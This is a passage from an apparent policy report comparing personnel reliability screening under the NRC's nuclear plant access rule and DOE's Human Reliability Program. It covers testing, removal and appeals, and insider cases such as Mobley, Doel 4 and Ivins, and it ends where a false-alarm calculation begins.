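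Most workers do not retake the psychological test while they keep their access. An engineer who passes it at 25 could work at the plant until retirement without another test, even though serious mental illness or addiction can begin at any age. The plant relies on her supervisor and coworkers to notice such problems. The rule in effect substitutes continuous observation for retesting, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how well that observation works. A contractor who spends more than a year away from nuclear work, however, has to repeat the assessment when she returns.

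The annual supervisory review is the main occasion when someone has to consider each worker. A supervisor who doesn't see a worker often enough to form an opinion must also interview the worker. The NRC now calls the review redundant for workers whose supervisors see them regularly, and would require it only for other workers.

The agency has a point, since a supervisor who works beside someone every day learns little from filling in a form about her. But the review also requires supervisors to answer the same question about everyone, which lets them raise a concern without seeming to accuse anyone. People who are reluctant to report a colleague unprompted may be more willing to do so when asked. The proposal also doesn't specify how many meetings or hours count as regular contact, so a supervisor who trusts a friend too much could skip the friend's review by saying he knows him well.

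### Whether repeat credit checks add anything

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would keep credit checks for new applicants but drop all later ones. It says operating experience has shown that credit rechecks "add little value", and that criminal record updates and behavioral observation find potential problems more effectively.

It gives no figures for this, such as how many credit rechecks licensees have done on reactor workers, how many turned up serious debts or how many led a reviewing official to act. When it proposed ending the ten-year reinvestigation for radioactive sources, by contrast, it said that no reinvestigation had led to a loss of access since 2013. Even if no credit recheck had led to action, the rechecks might still be useful, because workers who know that another check is coming may deal with their debts earlier or ask for help.

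The present rechecks are probably weak. If a worker's finances collapse at a random point in a five-year cycle, the credit check will alert the licensee an average of two and a half years later. For critical jobs, the average delay is 18 months. A person under pressure from a lender could easily do something desperate before then. Debt is also so common that most of the people a recheck identifies will be harmless, and the reviewing official may not know what to do about a nurse's large medical bills or a guard's second mortgage.

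The NRC's proposed substitutes don't adequately replace credit checks, though. Debt matters mainly because it might lead someone to break the law, and a criminal record only shows that they already have. Coworkers sometimes hear about money troubles, but people tend to hide them, and the research on reporting suggests that colleagues would regard them as private. A network administrator who loses $200,000 gambling may have no criminal record and seem cheerful at work, so her credit report is the only item in the program likely to show the loss.

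The federal government has moved the other way with people who hold security clearances. Its continuous vetting program searches financial as well as criminal records, so investigators can learn of problems between periodic reviews. The government worries more about spies than the NRC does, and spies often want money. Terrorists, the NRC's main concern, are less likely to recruit a plant worker with a bribe, although it is possible.

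The NRC's claim is therefore plausible for a cleaner whose credit the licensee checks every five years. It is least convincing for people in critical jobs, where the checks are more frequent and one bribed insider could do the most damage. Keeping the three-year recheck for that group alone would preserve most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. The NRC could also ask licensees how often a recheck revealed a problem they did not already know about. Those figures would be better evidence than a general appeal to experience.

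### Arrest alerts

The change with the clearest security benefit is to encourage licensees to join an arrest alert service such as the FBI's Rap Back. They would do so through a memorandum of understanding with the NRC, and could then repeat full criminal record checks less often.

For arrests, an alert is better than a recheck in almost every way. A guard arrested for assault a month after her last check could currently keep the arrest from the licensee for nearly three years, and an office cleaner could do so for nearly five. With Rap Back alerts, the licensee should learn of the arrest soon after the police submit the worker's fingerprints.

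Alerts would also help the licensee verify self-reports. If the FBI notifies the plant on Tuesday about an arrest the previous Saturday, and the pipefitter has said nothing by Friday, the reviewing official also has evidence about her honesty. Workers who know that the plant will be notified anyway have more reason to report promptly.

Self-reporting would still be necessary, because the service can only match fingerprints that someone has taken and sent in. It could miss an arrest in another country, or a court summons issued without fingerprinting the worker. Section 73.56 requires workers to report both.

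## The Energy Department's yearly reliability certification

The Department of Energy (DOE) requires the people who handle its nuclear weapons and weapons material to be recertified every year under its Human Reliability Program (HRP). Each year, a doctor and a psychologist see them, a supervisor and a program official assess them, and a security specialist reviews their file. Anyone who isn't recertified must stop doing the work. By contrast, a worker at a nuclear power plant can go five years between criminal record checks and may never take a second psychological test.

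*Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR Part 712) governs the certification and defines reliability as a person's ability to follow security and safety rules. A disloyal worker would fall short of that, as would a loyal one who drinks too much or is too ill to follow a procedure. Most of the yearly checks deal with health, drinking and conduct.

### Which jobs need certification

Part 712 itself lists the core jobs, such as handling, guarding or transporting nuclear weapons and weapons material. "Access" includes being close enough to steal, damage or tamper with the material despite the controls meant to prevent it. An electrician who works beside a weapon could therefore need certification without ever touching it.

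The senior federal manager at a site, or the official responsible for its HRP positions, can nominate jobs outside the core list. A more senior official must then approve the nomination, either the director of DOE's health, safety and security office, the head of the relevant DOE program, or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. A nominated job must have the potential to significantly affect national security or cause "unacceptable damage". DOE's definition of that phrase ranges from a nuclear detonation to an interruption of weapons work that seriously affects national security, so a nomination could cover someone who never goes near a weapon.

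Managers must try other controls first and get outside approval, which makes it harder for a cautious manager to enroll half the site's workers.

When DOE adds an existing job to the program, the person already in it must immediately sign the program's forms and take its initial training. The other checks follow "in an expedited manner", and the person can apparently keep working until they are finished. A new candidate must be certified before starting the job.

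Neither Part 712 nor DOE's guide for employees gives the number of people in the program.

### What a candidate needs

Every candidate needs a Q clearance, which allows access to classified information up to Top Secret when the job requires it. Federal investigators have already asked about foreign contacts by the time the HRP checks begin, a topic that investigators for a power plant don't have to cover.

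The candidate also signs releases that let DOE collect and share information about her, test her for drugs and alcohol, and have her medically examined. If she refuses, her application stops. She may later decline to answer a question, but DOE can then find that it lacks the evidence to certify her.

The only fixed limit on past drug use bars candidates who have used hallucinogens in the past five years, presumably because flashbacks can recur long after someone takes the drug. The rule is inconsistent about people who have had a flashback. Section 712.11 seems to exclude anyone who has ever had one from older use, while Section 712.37 requires only five years without a flashback and a record of acceptable work and behavior. DOE considers past use of other drugs mainly when it decides on the clearance.

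Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which looks for ties to foreign intelligence services and may include a polygraph. According to the Department of Energy's guide, every position required the evaluation until the department revised its counterintelligence rule and had each site designate the positions that need it. One passage of Part 712 still reads as if every candidate must complete the evaluation, but the list of entry conditions limits it to designated positions.

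### The yearly cycle

Suppose a technician assembles warheads at Pantex, DOE's weapons plant in Texas, and her certification expires in June. Before then, she resubmits part of the government's national security questionnaire to update her security file, and she repeats her HRP training.

Her supervisor reviews her based on personal knowledge. Unlike the NRC's access rule, Part 712 gives the supervisor a list of 13 kinds of warning sign. The list includes arrests, deceit, repeated money trouble, uncontrolled anger, absenteeism, depression and unusual stress, and ends with any conduct or circumstance that suggests someone is unreliable. A list this long makes it easier to justify raising a concern, but it also covers most people at some point, including anyone going through a divorce or caring for a newborn. A lot therefore still depends on the supervisor's judgment.

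The medical assessment comes next, and it can't begin until her employer has given the doctor and the psychologist an analysis of her job. They need it because the importance of a condition can depend on the job: poor color vision might be dangerous for someone who connects wires in a warhead but harmless for someone who reviews shipping plans. The doctor takes her medical history, examines her, orders laboratory tests and reviews her prescriptions. The conditions to look for include heart disease, neurological disease, hearing loss, addiction and mental illness.

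The psychologist interviews her every year and can adapt the questions to her answers. She took a written test when she joined the program and takes another every third year. Yearly interviews make it easier to notice changes in her, especially if the same psychologist does them each time, although the rule doesn't require that.

The HRP management official, who may work for DOE or for the contractor that runs the site, then reviews the supervisor's report, the medical assessment, and the drug and alcohol test results. Finally, a DOE security specialist reviews the worker's personnel security file. If the specialist finds a concern, DOE evaluates it under its clearance rule, 10 CFR Part 710.

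The certifying official, who is the site's senior federal manager or someone the manager designates, makes the decision. Any doubt about the technician counts against her.

| Step | Who does it | What they see | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | Her supervisor | Her conduct at work | Remove her from HRP duties at once |
| Medical assessment | A doctor and a psychologist, under the site's medical director | Medical and psychological records, the job analysis, and any relevant behavioral issues in her security file | Recommend removal or limits on her work |
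| Management evaluation | The HRP management official | The results of the two steps above and of her tests | Order her temporary removal |
| Security review | A DOE security specialist | Her personnel security file | Evaluate the concern under the clearance rule |
| Certification | The certifying official | The results of the earlier steps | Refuse to recertify her |

One weakness in the process is that if a worker's security review runs past the 12-month limit, the certifying official can recertify her while the review continues, as long as DOE has not suspended her clearance. At a power plant, if a recheck is late, the licensee must withdraw the worker's access until it is complete.

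Between reviews, she must immediately tell the medical staff about any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment, and report worrying behavior in herself or in certified colleagues. After five or more consecutive days of sick leave, she must see the doctor, the psychologist or the medical director in person before she returns to normal duties.

If she moves to an HRP job at another site, her certification transfers. The new site must add her to its testing program and train her on local procedures, and the 12 months are still counted from her last certification.

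### Drug and alcohol tests

Certified workers take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months. A power plant worker has about a 39 percent chance of being randomly tested in a given year.

Guaranteeing everyone a test makes some tests predictable. A technician last tested 11 months ago knows that another test must come within weeks, and she could stop using drugs until then. A site can reduce this problem by testing some people again soon after their last test, since the rule sets only a minimum frequency.

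The Code of Federal Regulations gives workers up to two hours to report for an unannounced test, and sites may allow less time. Workers also take tests after accidents, unsafe practices and other serious events, or when there is reasonable suspicion. At least two supervisors or managers must agree to a test based on suspicion, which gives the worker some protection against a boss with a grudge. One of them must be in the worker's chain of command or belong to the HRP's medical staff.

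If a worker uses illegal drugs or refuses a drug test, the supervisor must immediately remove her from HRP duties. A confirmed positive result also counts as a security concern, so she can lose her clearance.

The alcohol limit is 0.02 percent, half the NRC's usual limit. A worker at or above that level goes home and can't do HRP work for 24 hours, and her supervisor must also follow the immediate removal procedure.

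The Energy Department counts refusal of an alcohol test as a result of 0.02 percent, the lowest failing level, so a technician who expects to test at 0.10 would have a lower result recorded if she refused. But a refusal after a serious event requires her immediate removal, and a refusal at any time could count against her as a failure to cooperate. The NRC permanently bars anyone who refuses a test.

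People who work on nuclear explosives, and others whom DOE designates, may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. If their employer calls them in unexpectedly, they must be asked whether they have had any in the past eight hours. Those who answer "no" can start work but may still have to take an alcohol test.

Eight hours without drinking is not always long enough for the body to clear alcohol. Blood alcohol concentration typically falls by about 0.015 percentage points an hour, or roughly 0.12 over eight hours. A technician who stopped drinking at midnight with a concentration of 0.15 would have followed the rule but would still test at about 0.03 at eight in the morning.

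### Temporary removal

A supervisor who reasonably believes that the technician is unreliable must take her off HRP duties immediately. The supervisor must also bar her from the areas where the site keeps its most sensitive material, even with an escort, and must notify the HRP management official within 24 hours. The management official then has five business days to tell her in writing that she has been temporarily removed.

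Part 712 describes removal as a precaution, not a finding that the worker is unfit. Removal alone doesn't justify cutting the worker's pay or benefits or changing their employment status, so an unsure supervisor can remove someone without taking away their income. But the employer can still discipline the worker for whatever led to the removal, and the protection doesn't cover someone whose certification DOE has revoked.

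If the concern is medical, the management official needs a recommendation from the medical staff. If it is about security, the official must notify the certifying official and DOE's personnel security office. If the management official is satisfied that the technician still meets the requirements, the technician goes back to work. Otherwise, the management official sends a written history of the case to the certifying official, who can reinstate her, keep her off HRP duties while she completes treatment or another step, or recommend revoking her certification. Only the site manager can revoke it.

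The rule sets no limit on how long a temporary removal can last. The technician could spend a year on other work at full pay without a decision, and she can't ask for a hearing until the manager revokes her certification.

### How it differs from losing a clearance

A worker can lose HRP certification and still keep her security clearance. If the technician begins to have seizures, for example, her doctor may recommend taking her off weapons work, but the seizures are no reason to distrust her with secrets. She could move to a classified job outside the program.

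Certification requires a clearance, so a worker who loses hers can't stay in the program. If DOE suspends the technician's clearance over gambling debts, she is also temporarily removed from the HRP.

Even after DOE decides that the technician's debts no longer put her clearance at risk, it can consider the same debts again and refuse to certify her to return. This is harsh on her, but it makes sense if weapons work requires a higher standard than access to documents. Without this power, the HRP would add little to the clearance process when DOE had already considered a security concern.

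### Reconsideration, hearing and final decision

If the manager decides to revoke the technician's certification, the management official prepares a report on the reasons and a government lawyer checks it. The technician normally receives the report with the decision, but the manager can withhold parts that are exempt from release under privacy or records law. She has 20 working days to choose between two options:

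- She can ask the manager to reconsider. The manager has another 20 working days to answer, and that answer is final.
- She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge in DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals.

Reconsideration is quicker than a hearing, but the same manager decides. At a hearing, the worker can testify, call witnesses, cross-examine people who have made statements against her, and bring a lawyer at her own expense. Power plant workers who use the industry's review panel can't cross-examine anyone.

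She must show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertifying her, and the judge must resolve any doubt against her. The judge also may not consider evidence that she has reformed since the manager's decision. If the manager revoked her certification in March for drinking, proof that she stayed sober from April to September doesn't count.

The judge has 30 days after the transcript arrives or the record closes. The technician and the manager then each have 20 working days to seek review by the responsible DOE under secretary, who issues the final decision on the same record. The steps with deadlines would take about 15 weeks in total if each took its full time. The rule doesn't limit the wait for a hearing or the time the under secretary takes to decide, both of which would add to that total.

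If DOE revokes a worker's certification because she failed to cooperate, she can ask only for reconsideration. The rule otherwise provides a hearing when DOE revokes a certification, so a candidate DOE never certified apparently has no right to one.

### How judges assess reliability

The Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes decisions with the workers' names removed. Its clearance decisions are relevant because the HRP's security concerns go through the same process. ClearanceJobs (2018), a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that the office's fiscal 2017 statistics covered 96 appeals, including HRP cases. The most common issues were honesty and criminal conduct, mental conditions, alcohol misuse, and illegal drug use. These figures cover only people who contested a decision, so they don't measure how often DOE finds each problem.

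Applying to the HRP can put a worker's existing clearance at risk. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denial*, a contractor drank heavily one night in 2022, went to work the next day and was picked for a random drug and alcohol test. His result was 0.04 percent, below the level for being intoxicated on duty. But he was preparing to move into an HRP job, so the result led to a psychological evaluation, and he lost his clearance over concerns about his drinking. The test might have had little effect if he had stayed in his old job.

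Judges also look at longer patterns of drinking. In PSH-24-0174 (Department of Energy, 2025), the evidence included an explanation of a blood test for PEth, which reflects average drinking over about four weeks. A breath test detects alcohol from the past several hours, so the PEth test makes it much harder to hide regular heavy drinking by staying sober the night before. The worker submitted 20 exhibits and called five witnesses, including himself, while DOE submitted ten exhibits and called its psychologist.

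A test result can also raise doubts about a worker's honesty. In PSH-25-0214, published by the Department of Energy (2026), the local security office found a discrepancy between what a worker said he drank and his test results. It raised this under Guideline E, the clearance standard on personal conduct, under which a lack of candor can call a person's reliability into question. An honest account of heavy drinking would still have worried the office, but it would have avoided the concern about candor. However, people often underestimate how much they drink, and a judge may find it hard to tell a bad guess from a lie.

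Mental health often comes up alongside other problems. In PSH-25-0015, the Department of Energy (2025) cited alcohol, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. Under Part 712, medical staff must judge whether a diagnosed condition would keep the worker from doing the job safely and reliably, so a diagnosis doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

DOE's psychologist is an important witness in many of these cases. In PSH-25-0151, another DOE clearance case, the worker and three others testified on one side and DOE's contract psychologist on the other. Colleagues and relatives know how the worker usually behaves but may want to help him. The psychologist is more detached, though she may have met him only once and DOE pays her.

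Clearance hearings are more forgiving than HRP hearings when a worker has only recently recovered. A worker trying to keep a clearance can present evidence of recent treatment and months of sobriety, and judges often give both considerable weight. At an HRP hearing, recovery after the manager's decision is irrelevant, so a worker who stops drinking only then could win back the clearance and still lose the HRP job.

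### The 2018 revision and the plan for an expiry date

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) revised the program's rules. In its proposal, the Department of Energy (2017) aimed to give certified workers better guidance and make decisions more consistent. It proposed to clarify hearing procedures and who bears the burden of proof, add and change definitions, and state plainly that officials can review a security concern under the clearance rule, the HRP rule or both.

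The department's employee guide appears to describe the older version of the rule, and the differences suggest that workers have lost some protections. The guide requires a supervisor to give a removed worker the reason in writing within 24 hours. The present rule allows five business days and requires only a notice that she has been removed. The guide defines a safety concern as a "substantial" probability of harm, while the present rule requires only a "reasonable" one. The final decision has also moved from the deputy secretary to an under secretary, who is one level lower.

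The Department of Energy (2023) later amended Part 712 to reflect changes in its own organization, without redesigning the program.

In 2026 the department tried to give the rule an expiry date. President Trump had ordered several agencies in April 2025 to put "sunset" dates on many energy regulations, so that each would lapse unless the agency extended it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule on 29 May that would have let most of the affected regulations expire after one year. It gave Part 712 and six others five years because they help protect the department's staff, facilities, materials and information. The HRP would have lapsed in July 2031 unless the Secretary of Energy extended it.

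The department expected no significant objections, but it received some and withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect. The National Law Review's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* describes a comment warning that regulations could expire even if the department never held the public consultations it had promised. The HRP would then lose the legal basis for yearly certification through an oversight. An identical proposal, which the Department of Energy (2026) had published on the same day as the rule, was still pending after the withdrawal and had no date for a final decision.

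### Medical privacy

The HRP collects far more medical information than the NRC's program, and some of it reaches people outside the clinic. Under Part 712, the psychologist may share evaluation results only with the doctor and the medical director, and must store psychological records separately from the rest of the medical file. Federal privacy law covers the records, and disability law may also require contractors to keep them confidential.

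These safeguards protect the psychologist's notes better than they protect the conclusions. If the doctor decides that the technician no longer meets the requirements, the doctor must tell the management official immediately and explain why in writing within 24 hours. That official may work for the same contractor as the technician. The department's guide also says that the security specialist receives the technician's medical assessment before reviewing her file. The rule doesn't say how much detail the official or the specialist should get, so her employer could learn about a diagnosis that most workers can keep private.

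### Workers who avoid treatment

A technician who becomes depressed must tell the medical staff as soon as she needs treatment, but depression is also one of the warning signs that can lead a supervisor to remove her. She could avoid both reporting it and being removed by not seeing a doctor, and the program would then have made her less safe to work with.

One aim of Part 712 is early diagnosis and treatment. Workers can refer themselves for an evaluation, and the medical staff can recommend limits on someone's duties instead of removal. Someone who completes an approved drug or alcohol program can return, with unannounced tests and counseling for three years. Protecting workers' pay during temporary removal probably helps most, because it lowers the immediate financial cost of asking for help.

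This is a reasonable answer for a worker who believes it. The technician also knows that any doubt counts against her and that a late recovery won't save her certification at a hearing. Whether she speaks up may depend on what happened to the last colleague who did. DOE could address this by publishing how many workers report a condition each year and how many of them keep their certification. The rule already requires each site's medical director to send headquarters a yearly summary of HRP medical activity, so the department may have much of the data it needs.

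### Losing scarce staff

A site can't quickly replace a weapons technician who has a Q clearance and years of experience. Each removal leaves the work to fewer people, who may then become tired or stressed enough that their own reliability comes into question. Even after a week of flu, a worker must see the medical staff before returning to normal duties.

The department limits the losses mainly by keeping the program small, since managers must look for other controls before they nominate a job. An under secretary can also exempt someone from a certification requirement if doing so would not endanger life, property or national security. But Part 712 puts safety and security ahead of staffing when they conflict. That priority is easier to defend for people who assemble warheads than for those in nominated jobs further from the weapons, where a mistaken removal is almost as damaging and prevents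 less harm.

### The two programs compared

The NRC column below describes the rules in force, without the changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed in June.

| | DOE's HRP | NRC access program |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal official at the site | The licensee's reviewing official |
| Security clearance | Q clearance required | Not required |
| Full renewal | Every 12 months | None; separate rechecks every 1 to 5 years |
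| Physical examination | Every year | Not part of the access program |
| Psychological review | Interview every year, written test every third year | Test at entry; repeated within 5 years for critical jobs only |
| Random drug tests | Everyone, at least once a year | Tests equal to 50 percent of the workforce each year |
| Alcohol limit | 0.02 percent | 0.04 percent, falling to 0.02 during a shift |
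| Foreign influence | Covered by the clearance, plus a counterintelligence evaluation for some jobs | No specific check |
| Pay during an inquiry | Removal alone is no reason to cut it | Not protected by the access rule |
| Appeal | Administrative judge, then an under secretary | Internal review; arbitration for some union members |

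## What the record shows about results

Neither nuclear program has published good evidence that it prevents sabotage or theft. This doesn't mean the programs fail, because serious acts by insiders are so rare that a good program and a bad one could have the same record for decades. The record also doesn't include people who abandoned a plan because of the screening.

Suppose, for illustration, that American reactors run for 35 years without a serious act of insider sabotage. If such acts happened once every 12 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 35 years would be about 5 percent. The record would make frequent sabotage unlikely but wouldn't rule out occasional sabotage. It also couldn't show how much the screening helped, since plants have guards and fences too, and few people want to sabotage a reactor.

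### Outcomes and activity

Sabotage and theft are the outcomes that screening is meant to prevent, while denials, positive drug tests and removals are measures of a program's activity. Activity is easier to count than outcomes but harder to interpret. A rise in denials could mean that more applicants were dangerous, that investigators got better at detecting the dangerous ones, or that reviewing officials became stricter.

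The outcome figures for power plants are old. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites an NRC study that identified 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 operating reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. The period ended a decade before the NRC's 1991 access rule, so the figure can't show whether sabotage fell afterward. For later years the guide describes single cases, such as the apparent sabotage of a diesel generator at California's San Onofre plant in 2012. Engine coolant had got into the oil system, and the generator would have failed if the plant had needed emergency power.

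For DOE, the nearest equivalent comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) reported about 250 unclassified insider-threat incidents in 2017, according to International Business Times' *US Nuclear Secrets Vulnerable To Leak, Spies And 'Insider Threats'*. The incidents included sending classified information over unclassified systems and leaving security areas unattended, according to NBC News' *America's nuclear secrets are vulnerable to fraudsters and spies, watchdog report says*. GAO also described malicious cases, including that of a nuclear safety program manager who took almost $500,000 in bribes.

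Activity figures are more recent but patchy. The NRC reported 184 security inspections at power plants and certain fuel facilities in 2023, but that count doesn't measure whether the screening worked. Even basic HRP records have been incomplete. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017), which concerned guards at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, found that none of the organizations involved had a complete list of the guards who had temporarily lost their certification, with the dates of removal and return.

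| | Outcomes | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts, 1974–1980 | 1,174 drug and alcohol violations in 2025; 371 members of one union lost access over 32 years |
| Department of Energy | About 250 insider-threat incidents in 2017, including careless ones | No complete list of removals at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as of 2017 |

Realistic tests could provide better evidence. Licensees already send disguised samples to drug laboratories, and they could also send an invented applicant with a false job history through a contractor's background check. But the people being tested must not know about the test. Bunn and Sagan describe mock attacks at DOE's Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the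 contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

### Sharif Mobley

In March 2010, Yemen arrested Sharif Mobley, an American, as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Between 2002 and 2008 he had worked as a laborer at six US nuclear plants, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010). He spent 76 weeks at Salem and Hope Creek, two neighboring plants in New Jersey, and two to four weeks at each of the others.

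Mobley had unescorted access, so he presumably passed the usual background investigation, FBI record check, psychological assessment and drug test. He had no access to computer systems or to the plants' protected security information. Bunn and Sagan add that he could not enter the vital areas unescorted. Neither account connects him to sabotage.

The initial checks may have had nothing to find. NRC managers told the auditors they had no evidence that Mobley held extremist views before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. If he held no such views before then, a clean record and an ordinary psychological test result would have been accurate when he first applied.

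His coworkers had a better chance of noticing. He told some of them, "We are brothers in the union but if a Holy War comes, look out." He called non-Muslims infidels, and someone saw him looking at a website with a picture of a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known him since 2002 knew all this, but it came out only when the industry investigated after his arrest.

The training may help explain why coworkers did not report Mobley's remarks. NRC inspectors told the auditors that it mainly taught workers to recognize colleagues who were abusing drugs or alcohol, by signs such as shaky hands, yawning and temper outbursts. A worker trained to look for those signs might not have thought to report a remark about holy war. Workers would also have had to distinguish a possible threat from Mobley's religious beliefs, and many harmless people believe theirs is the only true faith. The current access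 rule requires an exam that covers signs of planned sabotage, but a worker can pass it and still take such a remark as a bad joke.

The auditors also noted that many former employers confirmed only dates of employment because they feared lawsuits, and that applicants didn't have to disclose foreign travel. The access rule still doesn't require anyone to ask about it. Asking would probably not have caught Mobley, who went to Yemen after his last plant job, but it might identify someone who trains abroad and then applies.

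The auditors also recommended that the NRC get direct access to the industry's shared personnel database. Inspectors had to ask licensees for the data, and one inspector described looking over an employee's shoulder at the screen. The public version of the audit blacks out the other two recommendations. NRC managers generally agreed with the findings, and the agency said it would improve its security procedures, as Security Magazine reported.

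### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine, which was in a non-nuclear part of the plant. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, and repairs were expected to cost €30 million. The reactor shut down automatically.

The lost electricity cost far more than the repairs. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the operator, Electrabel, could lose €40 million a month. The plant restarted on 19 December, so at that rate the total loss would have been about €180 million.

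An Electrabel spokesman said no outsiders had entered the Doel nuclear plant. Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably acted deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). Prosecutors considered terrorism and revenge, but their investigation ended after seven years without a result, as The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports.

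Doel is outside both American programs, and because the saboteur was never caught or identified, nobody can tell what the plant's screening missed. The saboteur could have been a recent hire with a false job history or an engineer with 20 years of good service and a grudge. The case does show how much damage one person inside a plant can do by opening a valve, without explosives or access to the reactor itself.

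Electrabel responded mostly with physical measures. In *Doel 4*, the company says it added many cameras, put extra locks on major equipment, closed some areas to staff and made access controls stricter. It also tried to make staff more aware of security. Locks and cameras work even when no one has guessed a person's motives.

### Bruce Ivins

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease research institute in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he alone was behind the anthrax letters of fall 2001, which killed five people and made 17 more ill, according to CBS News. He died by suicide in 2008, when the Justice Department was about to indict him, so the case never went to trial. A panel of scientists later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove his guilt, as KUNC (2011) reports.

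In 2009, a federal judge authorized a separate panel, made up largely of psychiatrists, to review Ivins' mental health records. According to Lawfare, the panel concluded that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms, and officials had not followed up on his troubling behavior, The Washington Times (2011) reports. The panel found that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" (quoted by Good Morning America).

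Ivins was enrolled in the Army's biological personnel reliability program, which, like the HRP, certifies people for work with dangerous materials. His case is evidence against that program only for the time he was enrolled. If he enrolled after the attacks, the program could not have stopped the letters, though it could still have failed to notice his illness.

The panel's independence is open to question. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed creating it, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. An article in The Hospitalist warned that psychologists in this kind of dual role risk unintended bias. These doubts bear more on Ivins' guilt than on screening. Even if someone else mailed the letters, the Army let a man with a serious, documented illness work with anthrax because he left it off a form and nobody checked.

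The HRP's yearly medical and psychological reviews are a stronger defense against this failure, but the program still relies on workers to report new conditions. Saathoff said Ivins had hidden his obsessions from family and friends, and Ivins might have hidden them in a yearly interview too. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to create a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed such a profile exists.

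### Warning signs in hindsight

Bunn and Sagan argue that background checks deserve less trust than organizations give them, because the checks miss things and people change after they are hired. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear site before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Bunn and Sagan would keep screening but want managers to plan as if some dangerous people will pass it.

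Their book collects failures, which suits its purpose but can't show how often screening succeeds. When a plant rejects an applicant for lying about a fraud conviction, he doesn't become a case study, and nobody knows what he would have done at the plant.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look more useful than they are. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, which found that 97 percent had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. In 92 percent of cases, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. To judge a warning sign, a company also needs to know how many harmless employees show it, and most people who argue with their boss never sabotage anything.

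### What auditors found at the Energy Department

GAO examined DOE's Insider Threat Program, which is separate from the HRP and coordinates the department's overall response to insider threats. More than eight years after the program began in 2014, it still lacked seven required measures, although independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. For example, the department did not ensure that employees were trained to identify and report possible insider threats.

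GAO partly blamed the way DOE had divided the work. The program's senior official was in the security office, while the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the Secretary of Energy, analyzed incidents and ran the response. This division made it easier for each office to have only part of the information about a worrying case.

DOE agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. In December 2024 it moved the analysis center into the program, under the senior official, and gave each site's insider threat group 14 detailed responsibilities in place of four vague ones. By May 2026, GAO had closed five recommendations and rated the other two, on tracking reviewers' advice and assessing the program's resources, as partially addressed. These changes improved the program's organization, but they don't show whether it now catches more insiders.

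The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management Controls over Selected Aspects of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability* (2009) examined the HRP more directly. Auditors surveyed two sites and read the plans of nine more. They found that the sites had enrolled the workers who needed certification and were renewing it on time.

The rules varied from site to site. The Pantex weapons plant let some workers return to duty eight hours after taking narcotic painkillers or sleeping pills. The Nevada Test Site's medical director recommended keeping such workers off sensitive duties until the drug had left their bodies. DOE's chief medical officer said a blanket eight-hour rule had no scientific basis, because drugs leave the bloodstream at different speeds. The auditors identified no case in which an impaired worker had performed critical duties.

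In one documented case, the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program missed anabolic steroid use among certified guards at Oak Ridge. Steroids can cause aggression, mood swings and depression, but the program did not test for them. The department had earlier commissioned a study of its drug tests after a 2006 inspection criticized the range of drugs they covered. The study concluded that testing for more was not warranted. Investigators learned of the steroid use only after an anonymous report. The department took action against six guards, some of whom resigned or lost their jobs. Some of the guards said they hadn't known they had to report steroid use.

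DOE's managers generally accepted the recommendations, except for part of one on certifying the officials who run the HRP. The eight-hour limit on drinking still doesn't cover every certified worker, so sites can differ on that point.

DOE also took a long time to decide cases. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations* (2016) covers the federal agents who transport nuclear weapons and weapons material. Agents who temporarily lost their certification went on paid leave while DOE reviewed their cases, which could take years. Officials said the department had been trying since about 2007 to fix this by rewriting the rule.

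Department of Energy managers agreed to consider time limits on temporary removals, but the rule still sets none, even after the department revised it in 2018. Long removals are hard on the agents, and the department loses skilled people for years without learning whether it was right to remove them.

A more recent audit by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), covers the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department has withheld it from the public because it contains controlled nuclear information. Withholding it may be justified, but outsiders have to judge the program mostly on older audits.

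### A false-alarm calculation

Auditors can check whether a site follows the rules, but a mathematical problem would remain even with perfect compliance. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any real program.

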